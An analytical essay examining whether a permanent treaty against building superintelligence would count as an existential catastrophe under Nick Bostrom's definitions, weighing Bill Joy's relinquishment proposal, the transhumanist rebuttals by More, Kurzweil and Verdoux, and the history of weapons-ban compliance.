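# Permanently giving up superintelligence as an existential catastrophe

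## The claim and the terms it uses

Suppose that all nations agree never to build superintelligence, a machine intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, and that they keep the agreement. Technology levels off somewhat above today's level. People live in peace and comfort on Earth for perhaps another billion years, until the brightening sun makes the planet uninhabitable and humanity dies out.

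In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential catastrophe broadly enough to include permanently giving up superintelligence. His definition covers human extinction, but also a future in which humanity survives and never gets close to the highest level of technology it could have reached. A treaty that permanently banned superintelligence to prevent extinction would therefore lead to an outcome in the same class as extinction.

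### Classification and policy

The claim that the future under the treaty belongs in the same class as extinction is separate from the policy conclusion that humanity should therefore not choose permanent relinquishment. "Relinquishment" is the computer scientist Bill Joy's term. His *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) called for limits on the most dangerous technologies and on the pursuit of some of the knowledge behind them. Relinquishment is permanent when no one could later reverse the decision.

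A person can consistently accept the classification and reject the policy conclusion. Bostrom writes that the definition of an existential catastrophe does not require it to be bad all things considered, although he expects most to be. He also allows that one could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. Signing the treaty, for example, would be the right choice if the only alternative were a machine that would kill everyone within ten years, but the long, comfortable future that followed would still be an existential catastrophe.

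This is possible because Bostrom defines extinction and permanent stagnation (his name for survival without full technological development) by purely descriptive criteria. To apply them, one checks whether humanity survived and which capabilities it acquired, but not whether people were happy. The classification is therefore fairly easy to establish, but it is a poor argument for doing anything, because meeting the criteria does not show that an outcome is bad.

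Bostrom considers stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction because both could forfeit enormous amounts of expected value. But this is a further claim with its own premises. To turn it into a guide for choices, he proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe.

Let p be the probability that humanity reaches an OK outcome if it builds superintelligence at some point. Under a treaty that is certain to hold for ever, the probability of an OK outcome is zero, because the treaty future is a catastrophe by definition. Maxipok therefore favours building superintelligence whenever p is greater than zero. If p is 1 per cent, it favours a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe, quite possibly extinction, over a billion comfortable years under the treaty.

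Maxipok has this result because it has only two grades for outcomes, OK and not OK. Suppose the best long future has a value of 1, extinction a value of 0, and the treaty future some value t in between. If every failed attempt at superintelligence ended in extinction, building it would have the higher expected value only when p, the probability of success, was greater than t. Someone who thinks the treaty future is half as good as the best one would want better than even odds before giving it up, while someone who thinks it is a billionth as good would take almost any odds. Maxipok in effect sets t to zero, but the classification doesn't determine t, so a reader who wants the policy conclusion has to argue separately for a low t. Bostrom fairly describes the rule as a prima facie suggestion without absolute validity.

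This matters in practice in late 2026 because companies are trying to build superintelligence and campaigners propose to ban it. Anyone weighing a ban needs to know whether it would be permanent in the relevant sense and, if so, whether that would be reason enough to oppose it.

### Superintelligence

In *FAQ*, a draft entry he circulated by email, Bostrom (1998) described a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the cleverest people at almost everything, from scientific creativity to social skills and general wisdom. A program that beats every human only at chess, or only at proving theorems, is therefore not a superintelligence.

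The 1998 entry left two things open. The first was the hardware. A superintelligence might run on one computer or a network of them, or it might be a human brain with extra circuitry. A treaty that bans only machine superintelligence would leave augmented brains legal, and it is unclear whether a humanity that took that route would have given up its potential. The opening case avoids this difficulty by supposing that technology in general levels off. From here on, "superintelligence" means machine superintelligence unless otherwise noted.

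Bostrom also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. This affects what humanity would be giving up, because building superintelligence doesn't guarantee a good future. One of the catastrophes in his 2013 paper is a world in which machines without any inner experience replace biological minds. Such a world might be immensely rich and capable, with nobody there to enjoy it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) describes a cruder failure, in which a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This literature therefore treats superintelligence both as one of the gravest dangers and as part of what humanity would lose by giving it up.

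### Extinction risk and existential risk

An extinction risk threatens to end humanity. An existential risk threatens either to end humanity or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. Every extinction risk is therefore existential, but some existential risks would leave billions of people alive.

Bostrom reached the wider notion in 2002 by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly they affect each one. For a single person, his "terminal" outcomes include severe permanent brain injury and a lifetime in prison as well as death. Someone imprisoned for life may be in good health but has still lost most of what their life could have held. An existential risk is one that threatens the whole species with a terminal outcome in this sense.

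Whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe depends mostly on whether it is permanent, not on how much suffering it involves. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, would in Bostrom's words be "extremely horrible", but neither would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could eventually recover. The treaty future contains nothing nearly as bad as either, but it is an existential catastrophe because humanity never gets out of it.

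The comparison with prison has a weakness. Bostrom described terminal harms as ones that kill people or radically reduce their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. A prisoner usually aspires to a life outside, but the people in the treaty future may aspire to exactly the life they have. If their future is still a catastrophe, it must be judged by a standard other than their own wishes. The two main candidates are the value of all the lives that never begin and the value of kinds of life that no present human can lead.

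### The total view

The first candidate comes from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains a larger sum of well-being. A world of ten billion people, each with a well-being of 80, has a total of 800 billion. A world of twenty billion people, each at 50, has a total of 1,000 billion, so it is better on the total view, even though everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the first. Ranking the two worlds by average well-being would reverse the order.

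It follows that an additional good life makes the world better, and that a good life that never begins is a loss. Bostrom made assumptions of this kind before estimating how bad an existential catastrophe would be. He assumed that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. He called this a simplified version of one important class of theories, and said he would not try to settle the underlying disagreement.

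Under those assumptions, the treaty future looks poor despite its comforts. It confines humanity to Earth and to the lifespan of Earth's biosphere, while a more advanced civilisation might fill other star systems with people for far longer. Even a billion good years on Earth may be worth very little compared with the lives of everyone who could have lived.

Many philosophers reject the total view. Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that it implies that, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion. Other philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Never existing isn't bad for anyone on this view, so the treaty is bad only for the people who do live under it, who miss whatever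 cures and longer lives superintelligence might have brought them. That loss could be large, but its size depends on how many people actually live and what they miss, and star systems left empty don't add to it.

Every theory in population ethics has awkward implications, so the repugnant conclusion does not refute the total view. It does show how much the policy conclusion depends on a disputed premise. The classification does not require that premise, because a philosopher with a person-affecting view can check as well as anyone whether humanity reached its technological ceiling.

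### Transhumanism and the posthuman

The second candidate, kinds of life beyond present human reach, comes from transhumanism. Version 2.1 of the *Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) describes transhumanism as a movement whose members think that people can and should use reason to fundamentally improve the human condition, above all with technologies that would end ageing and greatly increase people's mental and physical abilities. The FAQ defines a posthuman as a possible future being whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so radically that it would no longer be unambiguously human by current standards. It might never age, and it might be as far above any human genius as humans are above other primates. Posthumans could be artificial intelligences, human minds copied onto computers, or biological people after many smaller enhancements. The word does not imply that ordinary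 humans have disappeared.

Around 2000 the transhumanist movement was small. The philosopher Max More and Tom Morrow had started *Extropy* magazine in 1988. The Extropy Institute grew out of the magazine and ran conferences and an email list where many of the movement's ideas first circulated. The institute's early politics were markedly libertarian. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was meant to be more academically respectable and open to people of any political views. The association adopted the *Transhumanist FAQ* in 2001 and had about 3,000 members some years later.

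In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), Bostrom describes exploring the posthuman realm as the core value of transhumanism, and existential disaster as the "one kind of catastrophe that must be avoided at any cost". His reason is that the core value will go unrealised if humanity either dies out or permanently destroys its potential to develop further. Transhumanists therefore have reason to list a permanent halt beside extinction, since either one completely defeats their project. Somebody who never shared the project has less reason to pair them. This history explains where the pairing came from but doesn't refute it, because good definitions often come from people with strong commitments. By 2013, Bostrom had also replaced posthumanity in his classification with technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the feasible maximum.

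There is also some tension with the movement's own respect for choice. The 2003 FAQ calls for a world in which individuals may remain unenhanced if they prefer and others respect that decision. The treaty looks like the same decision made by everybody at once. A transhumanist can answer that a permanent treaty also decides for people not yet born, who might have chosen otherwise. That is a good answer, but it is an objection to binding later generations, so it would not apply to a treaty that each generation was free to reopen, however long the treaty lasted.

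### The order of the texts

The founding texts appeared within about three years. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published his essay in *Wired* in April 2000. More replied on 7 May with the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) published a milder rebuttal, *Promise and Peril*, on 23 October. Bostrom wrote the first version of his paper on existential risks in 2001 and published it in March 2002, thanking Joy and others for discussions. Version 2.1 of the *Transhumanist FAQ* came out in 2003.

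## Bill Joy's proposal and the transhumanist replies

### From self-replication to relinquishment

Joy dated his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a technology conference and heard him predict that people would merge with robots. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which people become nearly immortal this way. Joy, who had helped design three families of microprocessor, had always thought of conscious robots as science fiction. Advances in molecular electronics then persuaded him that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough to build what Kurzweil described.

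Joy's argument starts from the observation that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics could each produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ can multiply after a single accident or malicious release. Joy feared that genetic engineering could produce a designed plague and that nanotechnology could produce "gray goo", a mass of tiny replicating machines that destroys the biosphere. He also feared that robotics could produce intelligent machines that would make improved copies of themselves. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described how such machines might push humans out in a free market by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

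Joy thought the new technologies might let a small group or even one person do this sort of damage, which only states could do before. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required a large programme. He expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, without rare materials or large facilities.

Joy thought commerce made matters worse. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit, and competition would drive them on even without a war or an enemy. Each advance would look small and sensible, nobody would earn anything by publicising the dangers, and the breakthrough to uncontrolled replication might come suddenly.

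Some people were already suggesting that humanity should escape into space. Joy asked who would be responsible for the people left on Earth, and he suspected that the settlers would take their problems with them. He also considered defensive shields. Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology widely known, had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would fight dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a system could develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. He thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots would be about as dangerous as the threats themselves, and that nobody could build them in time. He concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic alternative.

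An argument by elimination depends on considering all the plausible options, and Joy considers few. He mentions legal liability and government regulation only in a footnote. He also dismisses shields quickly. A shield might go wrong, but he gives no reason to think this is as likely as an attack on a world without one.

It is also unclear how much Joy wanted to give up. He wrote of limiting "the technologies that are too dangerous", and he thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But his critics took him to mean whole fields of research. Kurzweil's reading deserves some weight because he had discussed the matter with Joy in public and in private, but the essay can also be read more narrowly. Joy set no date or condition for lifting the limits, though he did not say they had to be permanent.

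### The weapons conventions as a model

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the United States' decision, made alone and without preconditions, to stop developing biological weapons. He explained it as self-interest. Creating the weapons would take enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the United States would be safer if it didn't develop them. He saw the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as writing this choice into international law, and he hoped abolishing nuclear weapons would help build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies".

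Joy admitted that enforcement would be harder this time. A ban is easiest to verify when inspectors can readily tell forbidden work from permitted work. In 1945 they could do that reasonably well for nuclear technology, because its military and commercial uses were fairly separate and instruments could measure the radioactivity from atomic tests. But the same laboratory might use genetic engineering to make a medicine or a plague. Joy therefore wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as physical sites. Companies would have to disclose their trade secrets, presumably in return for new intellectual property protections. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy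 and freedom.

Joy never quite confronts a difficulty in his own proposal. If one person with the right knowledge can cause a catastrophe without special materials or a large site, inspectors have to watch nearly everybody. The stronger his case for the danger, the more intrusive his remedy has to be. A technology that needed huge, conspicuous facilities would be much easier to ban, but it would also be less frightening in the way he described.

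Joy also found relinquishment acceptable because he doubted that near immortality was the best possible utopia. If people copied their minds into machines, he thought the result would probably not be human in any sense we understand. He borrowed the French writer Jacques Attali's contrast between the utopias of eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity, and was drawn to fraternity, which rests on altruism. He and Kurzweil therefore disagreed about the value of what the technology might bring as well as its danger. Someone who wants an indefinitely long and enhanced life would give up far more under relinquishment than Joy thought he was giving up.

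### The objections to a ban

The transhumanists organised their response within weeks. In *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, More (2000) told the press on 18 May that Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More had joined him in rebutting the essay. Bostrom (2003) later collected the main objections in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, under the question of whether such dangerous technologies should be banned.

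All three authors held that the world would never agree to a ban. More, in his essay for the Extropy Institute, put the chances of global relinquishment at practically zero. He pointed out that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, and he asked how anyone could then restrain every company, government and hidden group. Kurzweil argued that nanotechnology results from every industry making its products smaller, so there is no central project to close down. Many separate teams with different goals are working toward it, and he thought a country or company that stopped would be committing economic suicide.

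The best answer is that feasibility changes. The FAQ concedes that new surveillance technology or changes in the international system can make a previously unverifiable ban verifiable. Kurzweil's point about miniaturisation is strong against a ban on nanotechnology in general, but much weaker against a ban on a specific product that only a few organisations could make. The number of people who would refuse to sign today is also weak evidence of how many would refuse after a serious accident.

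More's most impassioned objection was to a partial ban. If the careful countries stop and the others carry on, the most dangerous abilities end up with people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He hoped that Joy would not become the Neville Chamberlain of twenty-first-century technology. The FAQ makes the same point more calmly, saying that a ban may weaken those who obey it relative to less scrupulous groups.

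This objection assumes that having the technology protects its owner. That is often true, but Joy chose his example to show an exception. A stock of anthrax may deter an attack, but it does not protect a country from somebody else's anthrax, and vaccines and detectors do not require an offensive programme. A country that abstained from superintelligence would be at a terrible disadvantage if another country could build and control it, but an uncontrollable one would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else, so abstaining would give up no advantage.

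Kurzweil in particular stressed that a ban would drive the work underground, where it would continue free of ethics and regulation, and terrorists might gain a monopoly on deadly expertise. The FAQ adds that a ban would delay protective uses of the technology. Kurzweil cited computer viruses, self-replicating programs that hadn't existed a few decades earlier, as evidence that defences can keep up. He estimated that viruses did less than 0.1 per cent as much harm as computers and networks did good, and he expected people to respond far more intensely to replicators that could kill.

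Joy had already observed that a computer virus at worst disables a machine or a network. People can repair those and learn from the episode, which they cannot do after an extinction. The claim about going underground is also incomplete, because hidden researchers escape the regulators but lose open funding, large teams, publication and most of their suppliers. This hardly matters for work that one person can do in a garage, but it could enormously slow work that takes thousands of people and a great deal of equipment. A ban would also delay defences, but if it delays the threat by twenty years and the defence by ten, people will be better protected when the threat arrives.

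The FAQ calls superintelligence "especially worth promoting". A superintelligent system could advise on policy and speed up work on defences against dangerous nanomachines, so the FAQ recommends developing it before advanced nanotechnology. This is an example of differential technological development, the strategy of changing the order in which technologies arrive. On this view, giving up superintelligence also means giving up a tool against other dangers. The FAQ also warns that a badly designed superintelligence could cause human extinction, so the tool is worth having only if somebody can first make it safe.

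Finally, a ban would give up cures and wealth. Max More listed cancer, heart disease, Parkinson's disease, schizophrenia, chronic pain and ageing among the problems the new technologies might defeat, and called ordinary death a "serial extinction" that people had learned to overlook. Kurzweil asked whether we should tell cancer patients that we are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same methods. The FAQ adds that the poorest people may be more willing than others to accept risky developments that could improve their lives.

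Joy never denied these benefits, but he asked people to weigh them against any increase in the risk of extinction. Patients hoping for a cure also have an interest in avoiding a deadly plague. The objection is also much weaker against narrower bans. Kurzweil's question to the cancer patients is a reasonable challenge to a ban on all genetic engineering, but a ban on building new pathogens would not affect most of their treatments. It is harder to tell how strong the objection is to a ban on superintelligence, because nobody knows which cures ordinary research would eventually find without it.

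The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who was not part of the transhumanist movement, also objected. In excerpts from *Technology Review* that the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology organisation, posted, he said that people cannot even tell whether cars have been good for society on balance. He thought it absurd to expect them to judge unbuilt technologies, and he wanted to wait for evidence that the dangers were more than imaginary. Waiting is sensible when the early harms are small enough to learn from, but it is a poor policy for a danger whose first clear demonstration might kill everyone, which is the kind Joy believed he was writing about.

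### How well weapons bans have worked

More and Joy both appealed to the history of arms control, but that history supports Joy less than his essay suggests. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) summarised the biological weapons case for the US Congress. The United States announced the end of its offensive biological programme on 25 November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. Britain proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union at first opposed it, then changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the final wording with the Americans. They removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft.

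At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The treaty came into force in March 1975, and the Soviet Union violated it from then on. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight plants were ready to begin producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

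The West received a detailed inside account of the programme only in October 1989, when the head of one of its main institutes defected to Britain. CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, identifies him as Vladimir Pasechnik and calls him the programme's first major defector. In 1990 and 1991, American and British officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to close the programme down. Leitenberg says Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted to it in 1992. Talks on access to the Russian military laboratories continued until they collapsed in 1996, and three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

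Joy published his essay eight years after Yeltsin's admission but did not mention any of this. The omission is serious because the case closely fits More's warning. One side disarmed while the other signed the same treaty and secretly expanded its program, and for well over a decade the treaty gave nobody a way to prove it. The case also shows how far Joy's proposal went beyond its model. He wanted limits on the pursuit of knowledge and verification like that for biological weapons, but the negotiators had removed both the ban on research and the inspections from the convention.

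The treaty still has no settled verification system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists compliance and verification among seven subjects on which a working group is due to make recommendations to a review conference in 2027. The group had five negotiating days left after its August session. The US State Department believes that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department is also concerned about research in Russia and Iran and about undisclosed Chinese work. These are one government's assessments of its adversaries, but it would be rash to dismiss them after the Soviet case.

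The record for chemical and nuclear weapons is also mixed. Hernández and Quinn (2022), in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, reported that the United States had found Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria in breach of their commitments under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a later report, described by the Arms Control Association, the United States accused Russia of repeatedly using riot control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built a sophisticated arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

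Bans can still do some good. The United States did give up its offensive biological programme, and American and European aid later helped move much of the civilian side of the Soviet programme to legitimate work. Leitenberg found that virtually no proliferation had occurred from it. More's "practically zero" is a fair estimate of the chance that everyone will comply with a ban, but a treaty that most states obey can still reduce the number of weapons and of people who know how to make them.

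The political theorist Charles T. Rubin (2008), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, calls the transhumanists' reasoning "arms race logic": if we hold back, others will not, so we had better stay ahead. He takes it seriously but says it shows only that restraint is difficult, not that it is impossible or undesirable. Nuclear non-proliferation has sometimes failed, but hardly anyone concludes that governments should put bomb designs on the web and let people buy the materials freely. Restraint becomes more plausible, he adds, as more people agree on it and as enforcement improves. He also notes that the FAQ itself speaks of extending the rule of law internationally, which would weaken the conditions that make arms race logic most compelling.

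Rubin is right about the logic, but partial success is worth less for some technologies than for others. If ten countries might have built biological weapons and a treaty cuts that to two, the world is probably safer. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, cutting ten projects to two may only postpone the disaster. The delay could still be valuable, since people might use it to learn how to build superintelligence safely. But a ban meant to remove the danger for good would have to stop every serious violator, and no weapons convention has come close to that.

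These objections to relinquishment cannot all be true of the same ban, because a ban that soon collapses cannot cause permanent stagnation. A critic can still offer the two complaints as alternatives, arguing that a ban would either fail and leave the careless ahead or succeed and deprive humanity of its future. But evidence that a ban would fail, such as the Soviet programme, is also evidence that it would not cause permanent stagnation.

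### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil rebutted Joy's proposal but agreed with parts of his case. He often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers technically impossible, and he accepted that relinquishment "at the right level" was part of a responsible answer. He wrote that any disagreement between them was over the granularity of relinquishment, meaning how broadly people should give up technology. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to give up all of it. Kurzweil understood Joy to be proposing an end to whole fields, while he himself wanted to stop particular designs.

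His main example was a Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also suggested banning any replicator that carries its own instructions for replication. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had devised an alternative called the broadcast architecture, in which each machine must get those instructions from a secure central server. If the server stops sending them, the machines stop copying themselves. Living cells carry their instructions in their DNA, so the method cannot work for ordinary organisms.

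Kurzweil did not think such rules were enough. He also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, and he acknowledged the conflict with privacy. The objection that relinquishment would take away people's privacy therefore also applies to his plan, though to a lesser degree. Max More accepted voluntary fine-grained relinquishment where a safer route to the same benefit existed. But he expected less cautious developers to refuse even that, so he wanted open societies to speed up.

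Joy's favourite precedent, the 1972 convention, is itself fine-grained, since it bans biological weapons but not microbiology. The two men's positions are therefore closer than either suggested in 2000, though Joy could answer that the weapon is much harder to separate from the science in fields where the dangerous product and the useful one are nearly the same.

Five years later they agreed on one case. American government scientists had helped to reconstruct the influenza virus of 1918, which killed about 50 million people, and the US health department had published its full genome in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". They argued that making the virus from its genome would be easier than building an atomic bomb from a design, because it required no rare materials, and that the virus could kill far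 more people. They suggested that scientists publish particular findings, such as the effect of a key mutation, and share the full sequence only under suitable security. They also called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

Kurzweil and Joy had both changed their positions. Kurzweil now wanted to restrict the spread of a specific piece of knowledge, a small version of what Joy had asked for in 2000. Joy was calling for a crash programme of biological defence, although he had earlier written that these technologies were too powerful for shields to work in time. Rubin cited the editorial as evidence that Kurzweil could not really have believed the arms-race argument in its general form. If restraint by responsible people only ever helps the irresponsible, holding back the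 genome would have been pointless.

However, the agreement settles little about superintelligence. Kurzweil's examples in 2000 all concerned physical replicators, and he named no AI design that researchers should avoid while continuing other AI work. More's advice was to absorb machine intelligence into ourselves as it developed, so that there would never be two opposing sides. Even a narrow ban that left every other kind of AI research legal could, if permanent, keep humanity from ever having superintelligence.

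### A pessimist's case for going ahead

Most of Joy's transhumanist critics were optimistic about technology, but the case against relinquishment does not require optimism. In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, Verdoux (2009) held that progress was largely an illusion and that technology was the main source of danger to humanity, but he still concluded that transhumanism offered the safest route.

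Verdoux's pessimism rests partly on a count of the categories of existential risk. Bostrom had listed 23, and Verdoux reckoned that only one or two of them had existed before 1945. He inferred that technology would have multiplied the number of categories between 12 and 23 times from 1945 to 2045. This count is weak evidence about total danger, because one likely catastrophe adds more risk than twenty very unlikely ones, and Verdoux admitted that more categories do not necessarily mean a higher probability of catastrophe. He also cited estimates by several authors, but these covered different events and periods. John Leslie's 30 per cent was for human extinction within 500 years, while President Kennedy's 33 to 50 per cent was for nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

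His strongest argument was about defences. If engineers invent dangerous replicating nanomachines and then police nanomachines that control them perfectly, the world is only about as safe as it was before either existed, and it now depends on an expensive system that must not fail, even though people will call this progress. He also accused Kurzweil of attacking a straw man by asking who would want to return to the short, poor and diseased lives of a few centuries ago. Joy had proposed giving up certain future technologies, which would not require giving up existing ones such as antibiotics.

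Verdoux argued that the transhumanist programme would raise the probability of self-destruction, but that every alternative would raise it more. He rejected a return to hunting and gathering because the transition would cause immense suffering. He also opposed banning whole fields, citing the philosopher Mark Walker, who compared such a ban to the American prohibition of alcohol, which failed partly because the knowledge and equipment were widely available. Amateur biologists were already experimenting with DNA, and Verdoux expected a ban to produce more of them, working in secret. He doubted that anyone would consider them less of a risk than professional scientists in controlled laboratories. He also hoped that people with enhanced minds would be better at managing the dangers.

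The Soviet programme answers his question about amateurs fairly well. Professional scientists in state laboratories carried out the largest known violation of a ban on biological weapons, and they prepared to make pathogens by the thousand tons. The total danger depends on how many people are working, what resources they have and how careful each of them is. Like Joy, Verdoux argues by elimination and leaves out the intermediate options. He mentions fine-grained relinquishment in a note but does not test it as an alternative. If a narrow and well-policed ban were safer than the full transhumanist programme, he would have to prefer it by his own standard.

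### Whether survival is enough

In his essay, More also argued that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress. "I find mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate," he wrote. This is a claim about what makes a future worth having, so it would stand even if every practical objection to relinquishment failed.

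In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil argues about cures, money, terrorists and the right level of control, and makes no claim of this kind. Someone could change his mind by showing that a broader ban would work and sacrifice little. Verdoux's conclusion depends even more on feasibility, because he recommends transhumanism only as the option he thinks least likely to kill everyone.

It is unclear how strong a claim More was making. He may have meant only that survival is one good among several, so that a slightly better chance of survival would not justify an enormous loss of growth and knowledge. Almost everyone accepts something like that in their own life, since they take some risk of death for the sake of other things. Elsewhere in the essay, More says that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it drastically reduced the chance of extinction without sacrificing much, which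 suggests he was weighing survival against other goods. But he also approvingly quotes a passage from Nietzsche in which life would sooner perish than give up overcoming itself. That suggests a much stronger view, that no gain in safety could make up for the end of growth.

The stronger view is hard to defend as a reason to risk extinction, because extinction also ends the search for knowledge. Someone who valued only growth would have to compare the chances of growth on each path. If relinquishment is permanent, going ahead is the better choice even when success is unlikely, as maxipok also implies. If humanity can later reverse the decision, waiting may be better. A century of caution that raised the chance of eventually building superintelligence safely from 50 to 90 per cent would be worthwhile for someone with More's values, although that person and everyone they knew would probably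 die before they could benefit.

It also matters whose survival is at stake. A mountaineer who says that mere survival is not enough is usually risking her own life, and perhaps those of a few willing companions. A civilisation that builds an uncontrolled superintelligence risks the lives of billions of people, many of whom were never asked and would be content with a long and ordinary human future. More replied in effect that those billions also suffer and die without the new technologies. That is true, but it appeals to their welfare, so it would support giving up superintelligence if that served their welfare better.

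## How the definition makes never building superintelligence a catastrophe

More was stating his own values when he called mere survival inadequate. Two years later, Bostrom put a similar judgement into his definition of existential risk, which covers extinction and anything else that threatens to "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. That wording doesn't mention superintelligence, or even technology. Concluding from it that never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe takes several steps, and the last is less secure than it looks.

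### Potential and posthumanity

The definition does not specify what humanity has the potential to become. In Bostrom's 2002 classification, the answer is posthumanity, a society of radically enhanced beings. A "bang" is sudden extinction, through an accident or a deliberate act. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity permanently loses its potential to become posthuman. The other classes are posthuman futures that go wrong: a "shriek" realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable, and in a "whimper" a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

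The argument for counting a crunch as an existential disaster is roughly that humanity's potential is the potential to become posthuman. If humanity survives but can never become posthuman, it permanently loses most of that potential. This argument depends almost entirely on its first premise. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in justice, art or knowledge could accept the definition word for word and still deny that a civilisation of ordinary humans, steadily improving in those respects, had suffered a crunch. When Bostrom introduced the classes, he used the posthuman reading to classify disasters but did not argue for it.

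Bostrom's possible causes of a crunch include depleted resources, evolution towards lower intelligence, and a "misguided world government" or some other static social order. A deliberate halt belongs under the last of these. He imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement dominating the world, with surveillance or mind control good enough to prevent any revolt, and cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel whose citizens are mostly content. He used "technological arrest" not for a deliberate halt but for the possibility that the posthuman world is simply too difficult to reach.

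The word "misguided" is somewhat loaded. Bostrom's list has no entry for a government that stops because it has correctly judged the danger to be too great. The definition of a crunch would still cover that case, since it requires only that humanity has lost its posthuman potential, not that anyone made a mistake.

Later in the paper, Bostrom used "technological arrest" more loosely, to mean any failure to develop technological civilisation. He argued that we should not blame technology for the large risks it creates, because failing to develop it would itself be a crunch. He concluded that "without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risks would therefore be nil."

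Never building superintelligence is an existential catastrophe by definition. A doctor who counted never leaving hospital as a form of death could correctly tell patients who can't leave without a risky operation that they won't survive if they refuse it. But the patients would presumably want to know about the ordinary kind of death. If we count only extinctions, Bostrom's own assessment suggests that pursuing advanced technology is more dangerous in the near term than forgoing it. He thought that the greatest risks of the next couple of centuries came from advanced technological civilisation, whereas humans had survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. Over a billion years humanity probably would need technology to survive, if only to deal with asteroids and the brightening sun, but that claim depends on evidence about those hazards rather than on the definition.

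The sentence is also about technological civilisation as a whole, and a society that gives up one invention is hardly "without technology". Under the 2002 classes, giving up machine superintelligence does not count as a catastrophe. If people banned thinking machines but used biotechnology to become far more intelligent and live for thousands of years, they would be posthuman by Bostrom's description and would have escaped the crunch. The case against a selective ban therefore needed a different standard, which came later.

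He thought crunches were much less probable than bangs and advised against letting them dominate our thinking unless technological and economic development slowed substantially.

### The 2013 classes

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) gives an intermediate version, sorting possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. On a plateau, technology levels off before it fundamentally changes the human condition, so posthumanity was still the standard. By 2013 Bostrom had replaced that standard with technological maturity and introduced four new classes.

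In human extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently. "Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, so a much altered species or its machine descendants could be the ones to reach maturity.

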